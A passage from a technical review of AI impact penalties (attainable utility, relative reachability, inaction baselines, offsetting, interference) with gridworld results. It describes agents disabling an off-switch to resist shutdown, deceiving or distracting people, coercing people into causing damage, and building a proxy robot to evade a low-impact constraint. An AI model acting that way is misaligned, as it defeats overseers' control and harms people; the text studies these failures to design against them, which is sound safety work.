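which is the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing for one step. They also allow a designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead. The agent then maximises

*R_AUP*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

where *R* is the task reward and λ plays the part of β.

This scaling penalises the agent for finishing its task when reaching the goal ends the episode. The agent can collect no auxiliary reward after the end, so every *Qᵢ* falls to zero and the scaled penalty is 1, as if the agent had lost all its options. If the goal is worth 1, the agent gets 1 − λ for reaching it, so it never does when λ is above 1.

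#### Choosing the auxiliary goals

In their gridworld experiments, Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary reward functions at random, giving each state a number between 0 and 1. They normally used 30 functions, but five were enough for the agent to avoid the side effect. None of the functions contained information about side effects, so Turner and colleagues conclude that the attainable utilities of different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilled paint, for instance, hinders every goal that requires a clean floor.

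Random goals may be less sensitive to damage in a larger world, as the ten vases show. Suppose a patient agent can move to the best state within reach and stay there. The attainable utility of a random goal is then the highest number it assigns to any reachable state, which for *n* states averages *n*/(*n* + 1). Breaking one vase reduces *n* from 1,024 to 512 and the average from 0.9990 to 0.9981, a loss of about 0.001. Breaking nine lowers the average by 0.33, and breaking all ten lowers it by 0.5. Breaking the first few vases barely lowers the average because some other reachable state is nearly always about as good for a random goal.

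A designer cannot simply raise λ to compensate, because the agent stops finishing its task when λ exceeds 1. For the office robot with a goal worth 1, the detour around the vase reduced its reward by 0.02, so a penalty of 0.001 would be too small to make it go round. This calculation ignores how long the agent takes to reach each state, which affected the penalties in the gridworlds.

Turner and colleagues expect goals somewhat related to the task to work better. They imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keeping the value functions it learns. If the agent later gets a more ambitious task, AUP would penalise it for breaking vases, making a mess or interfering with the equipment, without anyone having to list these side effects. But choosing the training goals, like choosing Armstrong and Levinstein's utility functions, is an indirect way of choosing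 features. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that AUP also produced cautious behaviour in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules.

#### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming better able to achieve goals, as well as for becoming less able, because otherwise it may have reason to resist shutdown. If an agent predicts that its designers will switch it off, disabling the off-switch raises its attainable utility for almost every goal, since it can achieve nothing once off. A penalty on all changes in attainable utility discourages this, but a penalty on losses alone does not. In one of their gridworlds, an AUP agent that compared outcomes several steps ahead left the off-switch alone, but disabled it when the penalty covered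 only losses.

TurnTrout (Turner's pen name) introduced AUP in a 2018 forum post. A commenter asked whether the agent would prefer to seize control from humans or let them put it in a box that limits what it can do. Seizing control appears to preserve more of its abilities. TurnTrout answered that AUP compares each action with doing nothing. If the agent would end up in the box by default, going into the box carries no penalty and resisting carries a heavy one.

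Another commenter warned that penalising gains could make the agent settle for worse solutions than safety requires. The gridworld's off-switch could represent a supervisor's decision, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. Removing it changes the agent's abilities equally in both cases, so the penalty is the same, and the agent would need more information to behave correctly in both. Krakovna and colleagues likewise note that penalising all differences can obstruct desirable changes more than penalising only losses does.

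### The case against world states

AUP still computes its penalties from states. But in a later post, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, TurnTrout (2019) argues that an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want, and that impact is not primarily about the state of the world. This argument is about what people mean by impact, and it doesn't settle what a designer should build.

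One premise is that the importance of an event does not depend on what someone thinks the world is made of. A person who receives a $20,000 bonus would presumably find it just as important if they had never heard of atoms. This premise, like a similar point in *Embedded Agency*, is an objection to measuring impact by the movement of particles. It is a weaker objection to measures that use coarse features, because a state that records bank balances changes by the same amount whether or not anyone knows about atoms.

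TurnTrout's next premise is about ontological crises like those de Blanc described, but in people. A person might learn some physics and conclude that love cannot exist because there are only particles. If impact were a fixed function of the world's state, such a crisis should not change the person's sense of impact. TurnTrout recalls being unsure what was a big deal during such a crisis, and attributes this to uncertainty about which goals were worth achieving. This is one person's recollection, and a theory based on states could also explain it if people lose track of which features matter.

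The commenter jollybard objected that a concept like "vase" does not lose its meaning when someone's ontology changes, because people translate it into the new one. TurnTrout replied that this was a big part of the point. But de Blanc's corridor showed that a translation can preserve a goal and still distort a penalty on changes, so an agent's penalty may not survive a change of ontology even if people can easily translate "vase".

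If something jumbled stars that nobody could ever reach, the state of the universe would change enormously, but it would make no difference to us. TurnTrout accepts that an event must change something physically to have an impact, but denies that a physical change is enough. Relative reachability can already handle the star example, because the agent could not have arranged those stars either way, so the event does not reduce the set of states it can reach.

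The argument depends mostly on its remaining premise, TurnTrout's claim that preserving objects, or access to states, matters because of what people can do with them. In TurnTrout's view, weighting each state by how much people care about reaching it is a roundabout version of the attainable utility theory. The same argument can't be made against attainable utility, because nobody needs a further reason to want to be able to get what they want. Someone who values a forest or a work of art for its own sake might disagree, though TurnTrout could count its survival as one of the things that person wants.

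Even if all this is right, the representation still matters. TurnTrout concedes that an ontology that treats everything as a single state would not work, and requires one that can represent what people care about. This requirement is demanding. The state that omitted vases could be an excellent description for a robot whose only task is to cross the room, but attainable utility calculated from it would give no penalty for breaking a vase.

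### Whose representation, and whose goals

Ricardo Meneghin objected in a comment on TurnTrout's post that the jumbled stars are a huge change only to someone with a complete description of the universe. He argued that a useful agent has a simpler internal representation, which gives no weight to the air it displaces. If humans matter so much to the agent's plans that it might need to kill them, its representation must also give them a lot of weight, and in his view this would provide a useful impact measure without extra design work. TurnTrout did not reply.

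Kaj_Sotala, another commenter, described how such a representation might develop. People form concepts that group situations with similar prospects of reward. Money on the moon and money at Alpha Centauri both fall under "unreachable", so moving the money from one to the other changes nothing that matters. This supports Meneghin's suggestion that a good representation leaves out many irrelevant changes.

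But an agent's representation would leave out what is irrelevant to its own goals, which may include its side effects. If the vase does not slow the office robot down, the robot can plan its route without distinguishing an intact vase from a broken one. Representing humans in detail does not solve the problem, because an agent that models people as obstacles might record whether they can stop it but not whether they are well. Meneghin's free measure would work best for harms that involve things the agent already has to plan around.

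#### Real prospects and believed prospects

The commenter johnswentworth raised a different problem. An agent that maximises expected utility assigns value to variables in its model of the world, and some of these variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, people who believe in ghosts may want the ghosts to be happy. If an AI preserves how well these people *expect* they can satisfy their wishes, it can succeed by deceiving them about the ghosts. But it is unclear what it would mean for the AI to preserve their actual ability to make the ghosts happy.

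TurnTrout agreed and added the case of someone about to drive off a cliff. If the driver keeps thinking, they will notice the danger and lower their estimate of what they can still achieve, so an AI that protects that estimate has a reason to distract them.

Protecting the driver's real prospects is not simple either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the driver thinks the probability of getting home is 0.99. The real probability is 0 without a warning and 0.9 with one, and a warned driver would know this.

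| What the penalty counts | Staying silent | Giving a warning |
|---|---|---|
| any change in the driver's estimate | 0 | 0.09 |
| any change in the real probability | 0 | 0.9 |
| losses in the real probability | 0 | 0 |

A penalty on any change in the real probability discourages the warning most, because it counts rescuing the driver as a large impact. A penalty on losses alone permits the warning but does not encourage it. Gains were counted to stop an agent from protecting itself against shutdown, and that reason does not apply to the driver's prospects.

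TurnTrout accepted that the formal definitions were not good enough to be an AI's explicit objective. AUP is supposed to avoid this problem by penalising behaviour that would catastrophically take away people's power. The AI would then leave people able to get what they want, even though it was not trying to help them.

#### Whether the agent has to know human values

The commenter riceissa objected that if impact is a change in how well people can get what they want, an AI apparently has to know what they want before it can measure its impact. Without that knowledge, it would either do nothing or make many mistakes. But if researchers could teach an AI human values well enough, riceissa was unsure what attainable utility would add to safety. Riceissa also thought state-based measures were easier to calculate.

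Matthew Barnett replied that errors may matter less in a penalty than in a goal. An AI that maximises a slightly wrong version of human values might cause a catastrophe, whereas one that uses slightly wrong auxiliary goals might still preserve the right options. He cited Turner and colleagues' finding that AUP tends to preserve the ability to pursue the correct reward even when that reward is not in the auxiliary set. But in the vase example, goals about nine of the ten vases do nothing to protect the tenth unless some other goal depends on it, which suggests there is a limit to how wrong the auxiliary goals can be.

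TurnTrout agreed with Barnett but added that the theory only describes why people find things important. TurnTrout suggested that designers should perhaps not try to infer an AI's impact on human values, since that looks hard, and proposed instead asking why an AI with a goal would have an incentive to harm people catastrophically, then removing that incentive. Daniel Filan would have preferred to start from cases in which an AI system might behave badly and generalise from those, instead of analysing the word "impact". TurnTrout replied that the order was mostly a matter of exposition, and that arguing from test cases before agreeing on the purpose of low impact can mix up separate concerns.

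### The agent's options and other people's

AUP measures what the *agent* can still achieve, so the agent can remove other people's options while preserving its own. Suppose a robot tidying an office puts the only key to a filing cabinet on a high shelf that it can reach and the staff cannot. The staff lose access to the files, but the robot's attainable utility for goals involving them barely changes because it can still open the cabinet. If the robot instead hands the key to someone who locks it away, AUP may penalise it for giving up its own access.

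In the 2018 post, TurnTrout considered measuring what humanity can attain, but found this complicated and reported that using the agent's own attainable utilities gave better behaviour. One commenter showed how much the two measures can differ if the auxiliary goals depend only on the agent's actions and observations. In the commenter's example, the agent can either turn off its observations for an hour or use that hour to release a second agent that kills all humans and replaces them with robots that behave as the humans would have. When the first agent looks again, it observes what it would have observed anyway, so its attainable utilities for these goals are the same. To detect the difference, it would need goals that refer to the people themselves.

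Another commenter thought it hard to design an impact measure that is independent of human values, prevents every catastrophic plan and still lets the AI do something useful. A measure that gives every action a prohibitive penalty is safe and needs no knowledge of values, but the AI does nothing. The same conflict arises on a small scale in the example of the key and the shelf, where a designer can add the goal "the staff can open the cabinet" but has to know that the staff matter and that the cabinet is theirs to open.

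*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that imagines the consequences of its actions before it acts, penalises only the negative ones, and uses a theory of mind, a model of what others think and want. Such an agent could in principle notice that the staff cannot reach the shelf, but it would then depend on how accurately it models them, a dependence AUP was meant to avoid.

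In a later review of the 2018 post, TurnTrout proposed penalising the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. The reasoning is that, unless its goal is malicious, an agent seems to have an incentive to harm people only when this makes it more able to get what it wants. A penalty on gaining power could therefore prevent the worst outcomes without any knowledge of human values. But the robot that smashes a vase to save two steps gains hardly any power, so this penalty alone would not make it go round the vase.

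## Compared with what: the starting state and the world without the agent's action

Relative reachability and attainable utility both compare the actual state with a baseline, and the wrong baseline can make either of them encourage bad behaviour. Most work on impact penalties uses one of three baselines for the state at step *t*:

- The starting-state baseline is *s₀*, the state in which the agent began. The agent only has to remember one snapshot.
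- The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in at step *t* if the agent had taken the no-op at every step since the start. The agent has to simulate a long past that never happened, and needs to know how many steps to simulate.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then taken the no-op instead of its last action. The agent has to imagine a one-step alternative to what it has just done.

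The inaction baseline is the most demanding of the three because prediction errors accumulate. Suppose a model predicts the result of a no-op correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes never cancel out. A stepwise baseline then has a 0.99 probability of being correct at each step, while an inaction baseline's probability of being correct falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, by step 100. But a single step often misses delayed effects, so designers usually combine the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts to predict them.

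### The sushi and the vase on the belt

In a gridworld by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square closer to a diner after every action the agent takes. The diner eats the sushi when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or takes it off the belt.

In an example with invented timings, the diner eats the dish at step 3 and the agent could remove it at step 2. With the starting-state and inaction baselines, the penalty is 1 for each of the first five steps at which the dish is whole in the actual state and eaten in the baseline state, or the reverse. With the stepwise baseline, which uses rollouts, the penalty is 1 for each action that changes what eventually happens to the dish.

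| | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the dish on the belt | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the dish off the belt | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Under the starting-state baseline, the agent gets a lower penalty by stopping the diner from eating the meal. Both routes earn the same task reward, so any β above 0 makes the agent do this. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. It happens because the agent's snapshot of the starting state includes a whole dish but not what the diner was going to do, so the agent is penalised for every later change, whoever caused it. In both inaction baselines the diner eats as usual, so the agent gains nothing by intervening.

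A second gridworld replaces the sushi with a vase that breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 for taking the vase off. The episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the vase would break at step 3 and the agent removes it at step 2. If the agent puts it back at step 3, it breaks at step 4. With β = 1 and the same way of counting, the agent's total reward is:

| | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
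|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase on the belt | −18 | 0 | 0 |
| Take it off and keep it off | 50 | 32 | 49 |
| Take it off, then put it back | 33 | 49 | 48 |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent does best by rescuing the vase and then putting it back to be broken, which is called offsetting. It earns the reward for the rescue once, but is penalised at every later step for having a whole vase where the baseline has a broken one. A smaller β doesn't solve the problem, because keeping the vase is worth 50 − 18β and putting it back is worth 50 − β, which is higher for any positive β. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive because the agent is penalised for the rescue only once, at the step when it earns the reward, and putting the vase back would count as a new change.

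The two rescues are physically almost the same, and each incurs a penalty of 1 under the stepwise baseline. Only the task reward distinguishes taking the vase off the belt, which is the task, from taking the dish off, which is interference.

### The gridworld comparison

Krakovna and colleagues first posted their experiments in 2018 and revised them in 2019 to include the stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues had introduced. The agents in these experiments used tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table with one number for each action in each state and adjusts the numbers from experience until they approximate the total reward that each action leads to. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. Its rate of random exploration fell from 1 to 0 over the first 9,000 and stayed at 0 for the rest.

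The experiments paired the three baselines with eight versions of the deviation measures: two of unreachability, four of relative reachability and two of attainable utility. The versions differed in whether they discounted distant states and whether they counted only losses or all differences. Krakovna and colleagues left out undiscounted attainable utility because it did not converge reliably. They averaged each result over 20 runs and scaled it so that the best possible behaviour scored 1 and the unwanted behaviour scored 0.

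Besides the two conveyor belts, they used the box board and Turner and colleagues' off-switch board. The table lists the environments in which each pairing failed. They did not test the stepwise baseline on the off-switch board because their rollout method assumed a deterministic environment, and that board was not deterministic.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
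|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | box | box, belt vase | box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | box | box | box |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | sushi | belt vase, off-switch | none |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all differences | sushi | belt vase | none |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | sushi | off-switch | none |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all differences | sushi | belt vase | none |
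| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | sushi | belt vase (in some runs), off-switch | none |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all differences | sushi | belt vase | none |

With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 on the sushi board. Unreachability avoided interference there, but only because its penalty did not depend on the agent's behaviour. The agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty was always 1. The blog post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* explains that a constant penalty encourages the agent to make fewer moves, and interfering did not save any.

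On the belt-vase board, most measures led the agent to offset when used with the inaction baseline. The exceptions were the undiscounted measures that counted only losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so these measures did not penalise it and the agent had nothing to offset. In some runs, the agent also avoided offsetting with the discounted attainable utility measure that counted only losses, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to convergence problems. Undiscounted relative reachability that counted only losses was the only measure to pass both belt tests and the box test with the inaction baseline, but the agent using it disabled the off-switch.

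An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi board and 0.98 on the belt-vase board, so where agents with a penalty scored 0 on these boards, the penalty caused the bad behaviour. The successful pairings are also limited evidence, because this was an early proof of concept on tiny boards, each built to expose a particular fault, and the agents had a perfect model of what a no-op would do.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the stepwise comparison beyond such boards by scaling attainable utility preservation to large, randomly generated Game of Life worlds. A single random auxiliary reward was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects there. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, because that baseline does not penalise inaction or penalise the same action more than once.

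### When doing nothing causes a crash

A cleaning robot can usually stop safely, but if an agent driving a car on a winding road takes the no-op, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the stepwise baseline at every moment is therefore a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

Counting gains as well as losses makes this worse. Suppose the auxiliary goals are arriving, having an undamaged car and having coffee in the cup. Each has an attainable utility of 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if not, and the penalty is the average difference from the baseline.

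| What the agent does | Baseline: no-op, losses only | Baseline: no-op, all differences | Baseline: follow the road, all differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers carefully | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Steers but spills the coffee | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the baseline is a crash and all differences from it count, careful driving gets the largest penalty, and spilling the coffee reduces that penalty. Attainable utility preservation would also divide the penalty by what the agent could achieve after doing nothing. That value is close to zero after a crash, so the scaled penalty could become very large.

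Lindner and colleagues add that comparing against inaction from the start does not always help. For example, if the agent takes over from a human driver on a highway, the car is already moving in the starting state.

One fix, shown in the last column of the table, is to replace the no-op with a policy such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues say such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. An expert could design a safe policy for each environment, but Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and is not always feasible. They regard finding safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use impact penalties for such tasks.

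Researchers also disagree about whether a baseline should be safe. Lindner and colleagues think it should. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses a baseline to represent what happens by default, even if the result is bad, so that the agent is not penalised for outcomes it did not cause. A skilled driver's policy is a better standard for driving, but it no longer describes the world without the agent. It also requires the designer to specify much of the good behaviour that a general penalty was supposed to save them from specifying.

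#### The world in which nobody deployed the agent

Another fix is to distinguish an absent agent from an idle one. If nobody had deployed the driving agent, a person might be at the wheel. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the world without the agent its own transition probabilities instead of modelling it with a no-op action. The baseline trajectory starts when the agent becomes available and can include whatever people go on to do without it. They use the value of this trajectory as a threshold for harmful performance, not as part of a penalty.

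The drawback is that someone has to predict what people would do without the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein faced this difficulty with their baseline, the world in which the AI never comes on. They imagine sending the start signal through a wire in an unstable gas that might interrupt it, which gives that world a small but real probability. But they acknowledge in a footnote that if the signal failed, people would probably just try switching the AI on again. The baseline world would then contain the same AI slightly later, and even a drastic plan might appear to make little difference. They suggest making the AI ignore these future attempts, which would make its baseline less realistic.

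### Offsetting that a designer wants

The stepwise baseline prevents all offsetting, including some that a designer would want. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase in the house, so it should undo its own action by closing the door behind it.

Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 1. When the agent opens the door, the vase breaks in its inaction rollout, so the agent receives a penalty of 1. From then on the broken vase is the default outcome, and leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing the door doesn't remove the first penalty, and if the penalty counts all differences, the agent receives another 1 for saving the vase. Under the inaction baseline, the agent never left the house and the vase is whole, so the agent is penalised for the broken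 vase if it leaves the door open but not if it closes the door.

Opening the door was only a means to the task, whereas getting the vase off the conveyor belt was its purpose. A good rule would have the agent undo the first kind of effect and keep the second, but neither inaction baseline distinguishes between them. Krakovna and colleagues propose using the inaction baseline and building the distinction into the task reward. The designer would reward the agent at every step at which the vase is whole, instead of once for removing it from the belt.

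With a reward of 1 per step and the timings used earlier, keeping the vase off the belt is worth 20 − 18β and putting it back is worth 3 − β. The agent keeps the vase off the belt if β is below 1, so the repair works in this example as long as the reward at each step is larger than the penalty.

Lindner and colleagues identify three problems. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the finished task. Some tasks have no distinct finished state, because the agent earns rewards along the way. And an agent that continues to earn rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down. They conclude that researchers need a new baseline.

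Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. A robot that goes out for groceries would have a reason to close the door within that period, but not to reverse something it did a year ago. They think old changes are more dangerous to undo because people may since have made decisions that depend on them. However, the agent can still counteract the intended effect of its task within the period, and the comparison misses any harm that appears later.

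A designer could also restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the agent rescues the vase from the belt, the new baseline begins with the vase safe, so there is nothing to offset. The agent that goes to the store earns its reward only on arrival, so it still has a reason to close the door. But this works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. If the designer also gave the agent a small reward for leaving the house, the baseline would restart with the door open, and the agent would lose that reason to close it.

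### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 paper also replaces the impact penalty with an extra reward. Its reasoning is that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. The designer therefore imagines that an unknown second task will follow the current one, starting from whatever state the agent leaves behind.

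Each future task *i* is to reach a goal state. Its value, *Vᵢ*(*s*), is the discounted reachability of that goal from state *s*, or E[γ^*Nᵢ*(*s*)], where *Nᵢ*(*s*) is the number of steps the agent needs to reach it. The extra reward is an average of these values, weighted by how likely each task is. Krakovna and colleagues treat every goal state as equally likely. They multiply the average by β. Until the current episode ends, they also multiply it by 1 − γ, which they interpret as the chance that the current task stops at that step.

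On its own, this reward causes interference. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, no future task can use it, so the agent earns more reward by taking it away. Under the paper's formal test, there is an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, any policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy does.

The smallest example has two states. The baseline policy moves from the first to the second, and there is no way back. Staying in the first state earns more unless the future task in the second is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as the one in the first, which is 100 times as likely when γ = 0.99.

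To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent. It follows the baseline policy from the start for as many steps as the real agent has taken, which brings it to a state *s′*. Both agents then pursue the future task, and the real agent gets credit only when both have reached the goal:

*Vᵢ*(*s*, *s′*) = E[γ^max(*Nᵢ*(*s*), *Nᵢ*(*s′*))]

Suppose the reference agent needs ten steps and γ is 0.99. If the real agent needs five, the value is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, so the agent gets no bonus for being closer to the goal than the baseline. If the real agent needs fifteen, the value falls to 0.86. If the reference agent can't reach the goal, as with any task that uses the eaten sushi, the value is 0 whatever the real agent does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment no policy earns more of this reward than the baseline policy, and show that the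 reward then gives the same incentives as a version of relative reachability that penalises only losses.

They tested the method with Q-learning agents on the sushi board, a board with a vase in the agent's path, the box board, and two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban in which boxes stand between the agent and some coins. These agents learned the results of the no-op from experience instead of having a perfect model of it, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had not yet tried it. The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode. "Reversibility" is a reward for still being able to return to the starting state, and "network" means that a small neural network estimated the values of the future tasks.

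| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

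Adding the baseline changed only the sushi results, as expected, since nothing moved by itself on the other boards. On the three-coin board, which is still very small, the exact method ran out of memory and the network still caused about one side effect per episode, a third as many as with no extra reward.

The method also requires the designer to supply the baseline policy, and Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of policy to future work. Because the method measures inaction from the start, it permits unwanted offsetting as well as useful offsetting, so it relies on the task reward to keep the vase off the belt. Their proof also doesn't cover environments with chance events. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on one day in ten. The agent shouldn't stop the visitor on that day or break the vase itself on the other nine, so it needs to know which kind of day it is.

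### Agents that back each other up

A comparison with inaction can also miss harm that two agents cause together. Suppose two robots will break ten vases while clearing an office. If either robot stops, the other does the whole job and breaks the same ten vases. Each robot therefore gets a penalty of 0, because ten vases would be broken even if it did nothing. The starting-state baseline would detect the damage, but it can also encourage interference. A robot could even build a backup during one task to take over if it stops during the next, so that its actions in the next task appear to make no difference.

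Armstrong and Levinstein accept that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, so that it calculates its impact as if the others were off. The first robot would then compare ten broken vases with none. They say this patches one problem and does not prove that there are no other problems.

They use the same idea to get useful work out of low-impact AIs. In their example, people need to aim a laser at an asteroid that is heading for Earth. An AI called Alice calculates one coordinate and another called Bob calculates the other. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks Bob's coordinate, so Alice's giving the right answer has little impact. Bob reasons in the same way about Alice. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

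The drawback is that each AI has to plan for a world that is not the real one. If Alice and Bob are robots that can move around and see each other, each has to explain away the evidence that the other is on, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined. The forum post *high impact from low impact continued* describes what it calls a critical flaw. An AI that has to keep its impact low only if the other AI is off could build a robot that outputs the right coordinates in that case but does something else if the other AI is on. The penalty would not cover what the robot does in the real world, where both AIs are on.

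Comparing the actual office with one in which *both* robots are off would avoid these false beliefs. But someone would have to decide which agents to switch off together in the comparison, and each robot would then be held responsible for what the other does.

### Answering for what people do

The same problem arises when an agent's model treats people as objects that react to its actions. Suppose a robot moves a vase to the other end of a table, and a person who sees it there decides to break it. If the robot had done nothing, the person would have left the vase alone. The inaction baseline therefore contains an intact vase, and the robot incurs a penalty for the person's decision. It can reduce this penalty by preventing the person from acting. Researchers call such an agent clingy because it restrains other people's effects as well as its own.

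Clinginess differs from the interference in the sushi restaurant because the person at the table was reacting to the robot. No baseline in which the robot stays still includes that reaction. An inaction baseline does include the diner's meal, since the diner would have eaten the sushi whatever the agent did.

One proposed fix is to treat people's choices as their own. At each step, the agent simulates what would happen if it acted once more and then stopped, and what would happen if it stopped immediately. In both simulations, people respond to what they have seen the agent do so far. The agent is penalised only for effects that its own action adds, and only if they occur when it carries out the whole plan. It therefore receives no penalty for pushing a vase off a table and catching it, even though stopping after the push would have broken the vase.

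This repair requires the agent to identify the people around it and predict them well, and the number of simulations grows with the length of the plan. It also creates a loophole: an agent that isn't penalised for what people choose to do can reduce its penalty by persuading or threatening them into doing the damage. The designer would have to exclude choices influenced in this way, but it is hard to distinguish a vase someone broke under threat from one they broke freely without making value judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

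If the agent is penalised for people's reactions, it won't necessarily restrain them. Restraining someone is itself a large change, so the penalty might encourage the agent to influence people as little as possible. The result depends on how the deviation measure weighs the restraint against the reaction it prevents. If the broken vase counts as 1 and locking the person out of the room counts as 0.2, the robot locks the door.

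## Three readings of "what would have happened"

The "what would have happened" in an inaction baseline can mean at least three things:

- *Conditioning* compares the worlds in which the agent is on with the worlds in which it is off, whatever the reason it is off. The agent needs only probabilities for this.
- *Intervening* compares what follows if someone switches the agent on with what follows if someone switches it off. The agent needs a causal model, which specifies which events influence which others.
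- The *strict counterfactual* takes a single course of events and changes only the agent's action, keeping every chance event as it was. The agent needs a causal model that also includes the random inputs, such as gusts of wind.

The Oxford thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates the differences with a lawn. A sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 10% when it is off. Seeing healthy grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is on from 0.5 to 0.9. Laying healthy turf leaves that probability at 0.5, because the grass does not affect the sprinkler.

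Carey also shows that two models can predict the same results for every such experiment but give different answers to the strict counterfactual. In a version with slightly different numbers, suppose that 90% of lawns need water and 10% need dry ground. The sprinkler then ruins 10% of all lawns, which would have been healthy without it. Suppose instead that 80% need water, 10% thrive either way and 10% die either way. The sprinkler then ruins no lawns, but in both cases 90% of lawns are healthy with it and 10% without it.

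### When the laboratory burns down

Armstrong and Levinstein define their penalty by conditioning on whether the AI is on. They use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, but note in a footnote that a counterfactual comparison may be better for someone interested in the AI's causal consequences.

The choice matters when the AI is off for a reason. Suppose that in every 1,000 attempts to start an AI, a fire destroys the laboratory and keeps the AI off 9 times, and a loose plug keeps it off once. Learning that the AI is off therefore raises the probability of a fire from 0.009 to 0.9, whereas switching the AI off leaves it at 0.009. The table shows how much the probability of a burnt laboratory differs between "on" and "off".

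| What the AI does | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the laboratory alone | 0.9 | 0 |
| Burns it down | 0.1 | 0.991 |

Conditioning penalises the AI for the absence of a fire, even though the AI had nothing to do with that absence. The AI can reduce the penalty by starting a fire.

Armstrong and Levinstein's noisy wire can prevent this. If an unstable gas alone determines whether the start signal gets through, it works like the coin toss in a randomised trial, and conditioning gives the same answer as intervening. But they also want the AI to be almost certain to come on. If the gas blocks the signal once in a million attempts and fires stop it 9 times in 1,000, then when the AI is off, the cause is almost always a fire. The designer would have to condition on the gas blocking the signal, not just on the AI being off.

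### The wind and the vase

Intervening and the strict counterfactual can also give different answers. This example is not from a published source. A vase stands on a table by an open window. The wind is equally likely to blow left or right, and the vase falls if it blows left. If a robot turns the table round, the vase falls when the wind blows right instead of left.

The probability of a fall is one half whether or not the robot turns the table, so comparing the two distributions shows no impact. But whichever way the wind blows, turning the table changes what happens to the vase. In the table below, the first column of numbers gives the change in the probability of a fall, and the other two give the probability that the outcome differs from that of a simulation in which the robot does nothing.

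| What the robot does | Comparing distributions | Same wind in both | Wind drawn separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Turns the table | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Knocks the vase over | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the wind is drawn separately for each simulation, two simulations of doing nothing disagree half the time, so even inaction appears to have an impact. The penalty is therefore the same for all three actions. A designer can avoid this in a simulator by using the same random draws in both runs, but nobody can replay the wind in a real office.

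Neither of the other two columns is clearly the better choice for a designer. The strict counterfactual counts turning the table as a bigger impact than knocking the vase over, even though turning the table leaves the vase as likely to survive as before. Comparing distributions avoids this problem, but the result depends on what the robot knows. If the robot already knows the wind is blowing right, turning the table raises the probability of a fall from 0 to 1. In the disagreement about the sneeze and the hurricane, Christiano compared distributions and wedrifid used the strict counterfactual.

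Naiff and Goel treat reasoning about past events as counterfactual and reasoning about future ones as causal, so they expect a baseline of future inaction to avoid counterfactuals. But both readings are available before the wind has blown, so moving the comparison into the future doesn't settle which one to use.

### Impact incentives

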